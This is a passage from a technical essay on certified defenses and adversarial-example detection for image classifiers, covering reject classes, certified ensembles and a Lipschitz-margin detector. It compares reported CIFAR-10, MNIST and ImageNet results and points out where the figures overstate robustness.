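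The 2020 classifier would therefore give a detector with at least 39% certified accuracy at 8/255, slightly more than the purpose-built detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues. But it would accept and correctly label only 39% of clean images, compared with 44.4% for theirs.

Wong and Kolter had already used certificates in a stricter way in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017). If the system accepts only inputs it can certify at the full epsilon, it rejects every attack that changes the classifier's answer, because the original image is within epsilon and the classifier labels it differently. This protects every image, including those without a certificate of their own. But the system also rejects every clean image it can't certify. For the 2020 classifier at 8/255, only 33% of clean images would be accepted with the right label.

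### Several reject classes

The best later result in this line of work comes from Baharlouei and colleagues, who gave the network several reject classes. They explain the benefit with an artificial example in which clean inputs cluster around 0 and attacked ones around −10 and 10, with twice as many attacked as clean. A linear network with one reject class can reject the attacked inputs on only one side and has an error of about 34%, while a second reject class lets it reject those on both sides and brings the error below 10%.

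Extra reject classes can fail on the same images, as the members of an ensemble can. In a small CIFAR-10 network with ten reject classes, several learned to catch similar images, and the network did worse than one with a single reject class. Baharlouei and colleagues fixed this by penalising reject classes that contribute too little.

These are their CIFAR-10 results for a deeper network, converted from error rates. "Certified" in the last three rows means the network meets the reject-class condition.

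| Training and verifier | Clean accuracy, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Clean accuracy, 16/255 | Certified, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, no reject class | 49.5% | 31.6% | 31.0% | 21.9% |
| IBP-CROWN, no reject class | 46.0% | 33.1% | 33.9% | 23.2% |
| One reject class | 44.4% | 36.4% | 33.6% | 32.1% |
| Several reject classes, checked with IBP | 43.3% | 38.6% | 33.8% | 35.4% |
| The same, checked with β-CROWN | 43.3% | 42.5% | 33.8% | 37.2% |

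The rise from 36.4% to 42.5% at 8/255 overstates the benefit of extra reject classes, because about four of the six points come from verifying with β-CROWN instead of IBP. When IBP is used for both networks, the gain is about two points at 8/255 and three at 16/255. The paper gives no β-CROWN result for the deep network with one reject class.

At 16/255, the certified figures for several reject classes are higher than the clean accuracy. This can't happen under Tramèr's definition, which counts every error on a clean image as a failure. The condition that Baharlouei and colleagues prove does not require the network to accept the clean image, so an image can count as certified even if the network rejects its clean version. This must be true of at least 3.4% of the test images, so robust accuracy with detection is at most 33.8%, not 37.2%. The 2021 detector uses the same condition, so the 37%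 and 32% in Tramèr's comparison may also be slightly too high.

Another pair of figures is inconsistent. Baharlouei and colleagues report that PGD succeeded on 60.3% of images at 8/255, but their β-CROWN result puts the maximum at 57.6%. The clean errors in the two tests differ slightly (56.4% and 56.7%), so the tests may have used different networks. Alternatively, the PGD test may have counted rejected clean images as failures. I trust the general improvement more than the exact figure of 42.5%.

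### Three conditions for an ensemble

Certificates can also answer a question that transfer tests leave open, namely whether any single image within the bound defeats all members of an ensemble. Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, defined three ways to combine models and a condition for each:

| Rule | What the system outputs | The ensemble is robust on an image if |
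|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | The label that all models give, otherwise "reject" | No image within the bound gets the same wrong label from every model |
| Majority | The label that more than half of the models give, otherwise "reject" | No image within the bound gets the same wrong label from more than half of the models |
| Averaging | The label with the highest average score | No image within the bound gives a wrong label the highest average score |

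The simplest way to certify a unanimous or majority vote is to check each model separately. For unanimity, one certified model is enough, because that model gives no wrong answer within the bound. A majority vote needs certificates for more than half of the models. This method fails to certify many safe images, because two models can each be fooled within the bound even when no single altered image fools both.

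Averaging allows a better check, because the average of several networks is one larger network, which a certifier for single models can handle. A certificate for averaging also covers unanimity. If the average score for "cat" is above the average for "dog" on every permitted image, then on each of those images at least one model must score "cat" above "dog", so the models can't all answer "dog".

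Jonas and Evans tested this on MNIST at an epsilon of 0.1, using Wong and Kolter's certification method. They trained each member to resist attacks on only some of the digits. In one pair, for example, one model specialised in 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, and the other in the rest. The best ensemble of each size did as follows:

| System | Certified, averaging | Clean error, averaging | Certified, unanimity | Clean images rejected, unanimity |
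|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all digits | 72.7% (single model) | 5.0% (single model) | – | – |
| Two models | 78.1% | 3.0% | 77.3% | 6.0% |
| Five models | 85.3% | 1.7% | 84.1% | 8.1% |
| Ten models | 85.6% | 1.5% | 85.4% | 9.7% |

This is good evidence that members with different strengths can protect each other against every attack within a bound. Going from one model to five adds 12.6 points, and the averaging system rejects no clean images. Going from five to ten adds only 0.3 points. Each member had the same architecture as the single model, so the ensembles were also two to ten times larger. Jonas and Evans did not test one network of the same total size.

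Unanimity has a lower error on clean images, 0.1% with ten models, but it rejects up to 9.7% of them. Its condition also doesn't depend on whether the system accepts the clean image. If every rejected image were among the certified ones, the ten models' robust accuracy with detection would be 75.7%, only three points above the single model's. Jonas and Evans's breakdown puts certified and rejected images in separate groups, which would make this accuracy about 85%.

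The majority rule produced almost no certificates for the five-model ensembles. A model specialising in two digits could certify only about 16% of all images, so three such models hardly ever certified the same one. This is a failure of the proof method, and the ensembles may be much more robust than the result suggests.

The method also did poorly with another kind of specialist, certifying only 35.6% of images when one model resisted attacks aimed at even digits and the other resisted attacks aimed at odd digits. For an ensemble that requires unanimity, checking each wrong label separately could do much better. If one model provably never outputs "7" and the other provably never outputs "4", the ensemble can't output either, even though neither model is safe by itself.

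All of these networks were small. Jonas and Evans also tried an exact solver, but it was too slow for all but very shallow networks. Their approach excludes ensembles that add random noise to the input. For those ensembles, a defender can prove only that the answer is probably right.

### A guarantee in L2 distance

The methods above need networks trained for certification. A detector from October 2026 works with existing classifiers, but its guarantee limits L2 distance. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use the margin q, which is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. They also use the Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much the scores can change per unit of L2 distance. If an attack of size ε or less turns x into x̂ and changes the label, then:

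q(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ε − q(x)

The attacker has to use some of the permitted change to remove the original label's lead, and only the rest can build a lead for the wrong label. If L is 1, ε is 0.5 and the original margin is 0.3, the attacked image's margin is at most 0.41. The defender doesn't know the original margin, but it is never negative, so the attacked image's margin can't exceed 0.71. Rejecting every input with a margin of up to 0.71 would therefore catch all successful attacks, but it would also reject every clean image whose margin is that small.

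Zhang and colleagues first tested the inequality on a CIFAR-10 network designed to keep L at 1. They report that the detector caught every successful attack, with false positive rates of 10.5% at an L2 distance of 0.1, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95.0% at 1.0.

For an ordinary network, any provable value of L is too large to be useful. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate it separately for each input, from how the margin changes nearby. The guarantee holds only where the estimate is high enough. On 500 ImageNet images with a standard ResNet-50, their two versions gave these results:

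| L2 bound | False positive rate | Successful attacks caught | Caught and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0% and 9.4% | 99.5% and 99.7% | 20.4% and 63.8% |
| 0.5 | 34.4% and 32.8% | 99.6% and 99.3% | 38.1% and 80.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.8% and 53.5% | 99.8% and 99.8% | 41.9% and 76.3% |

The percentages in the last column describe only the attacks in the test. Checking whether an estimate of L is high enough requires the clean original, which a defender doesn't have, so a defender can't obtain the same certificate for a new input. The detector-aware attack evaded detection on at most 2.8% of ImageNet images, but it only tried to increase the wrong label's margin. An attacker could also look for images on which the estimate of L is too low.

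Even a full guarantee at these L2 distances would cover very little under an L-infinity bound. A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Changing each by 1/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.5, and changing each by 8/255 gives about 12.2. The largest L2 bound in the table is therefore too small to cover all attacks at 1/255. The detector already rejects more than half of clean images at that bound.

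### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate at 8/255 does not cover a change of 9/255, a small rotation or a sticker on a road sign. Zhang and colleagues state that they make no claim about attacks beyond their declared bound. If an attacker changes a cat picture by 30/255 so that the classifier labels it "dog", every image within 8/255 of the result may also be labelled "dog", in which case the altered image could itself be certified. A certificate for an incoming image therefore proves that its label is stable within the bound, but the label may still be wrong.

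In the proof, the original label counts as the right answer for every image within the bound. A classifier certified to keep that label would be certified to give the wrong answer on images like those that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid.

Certified detection also doesn't protect against an attacker who only wants a moderation system to stop answering or to send thousands of harmless pictures to human reviewers, because the guarantee allows the system to reject images.

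The networks are a further limit. Baharlouei and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional layers and two other layers, and say that the computation needed for training has largely confined such methods to MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their network at 8/255 mislabels or rejects 57% of clean images. Wu and colleagues' classifier mislabels about 4% and has 75% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same bound, though that accuracy is not proved. For most uses I would still choose the uncertified classifier, because few applications can tolerate having more than half of their ordinary inputs mislabelled or rejected.
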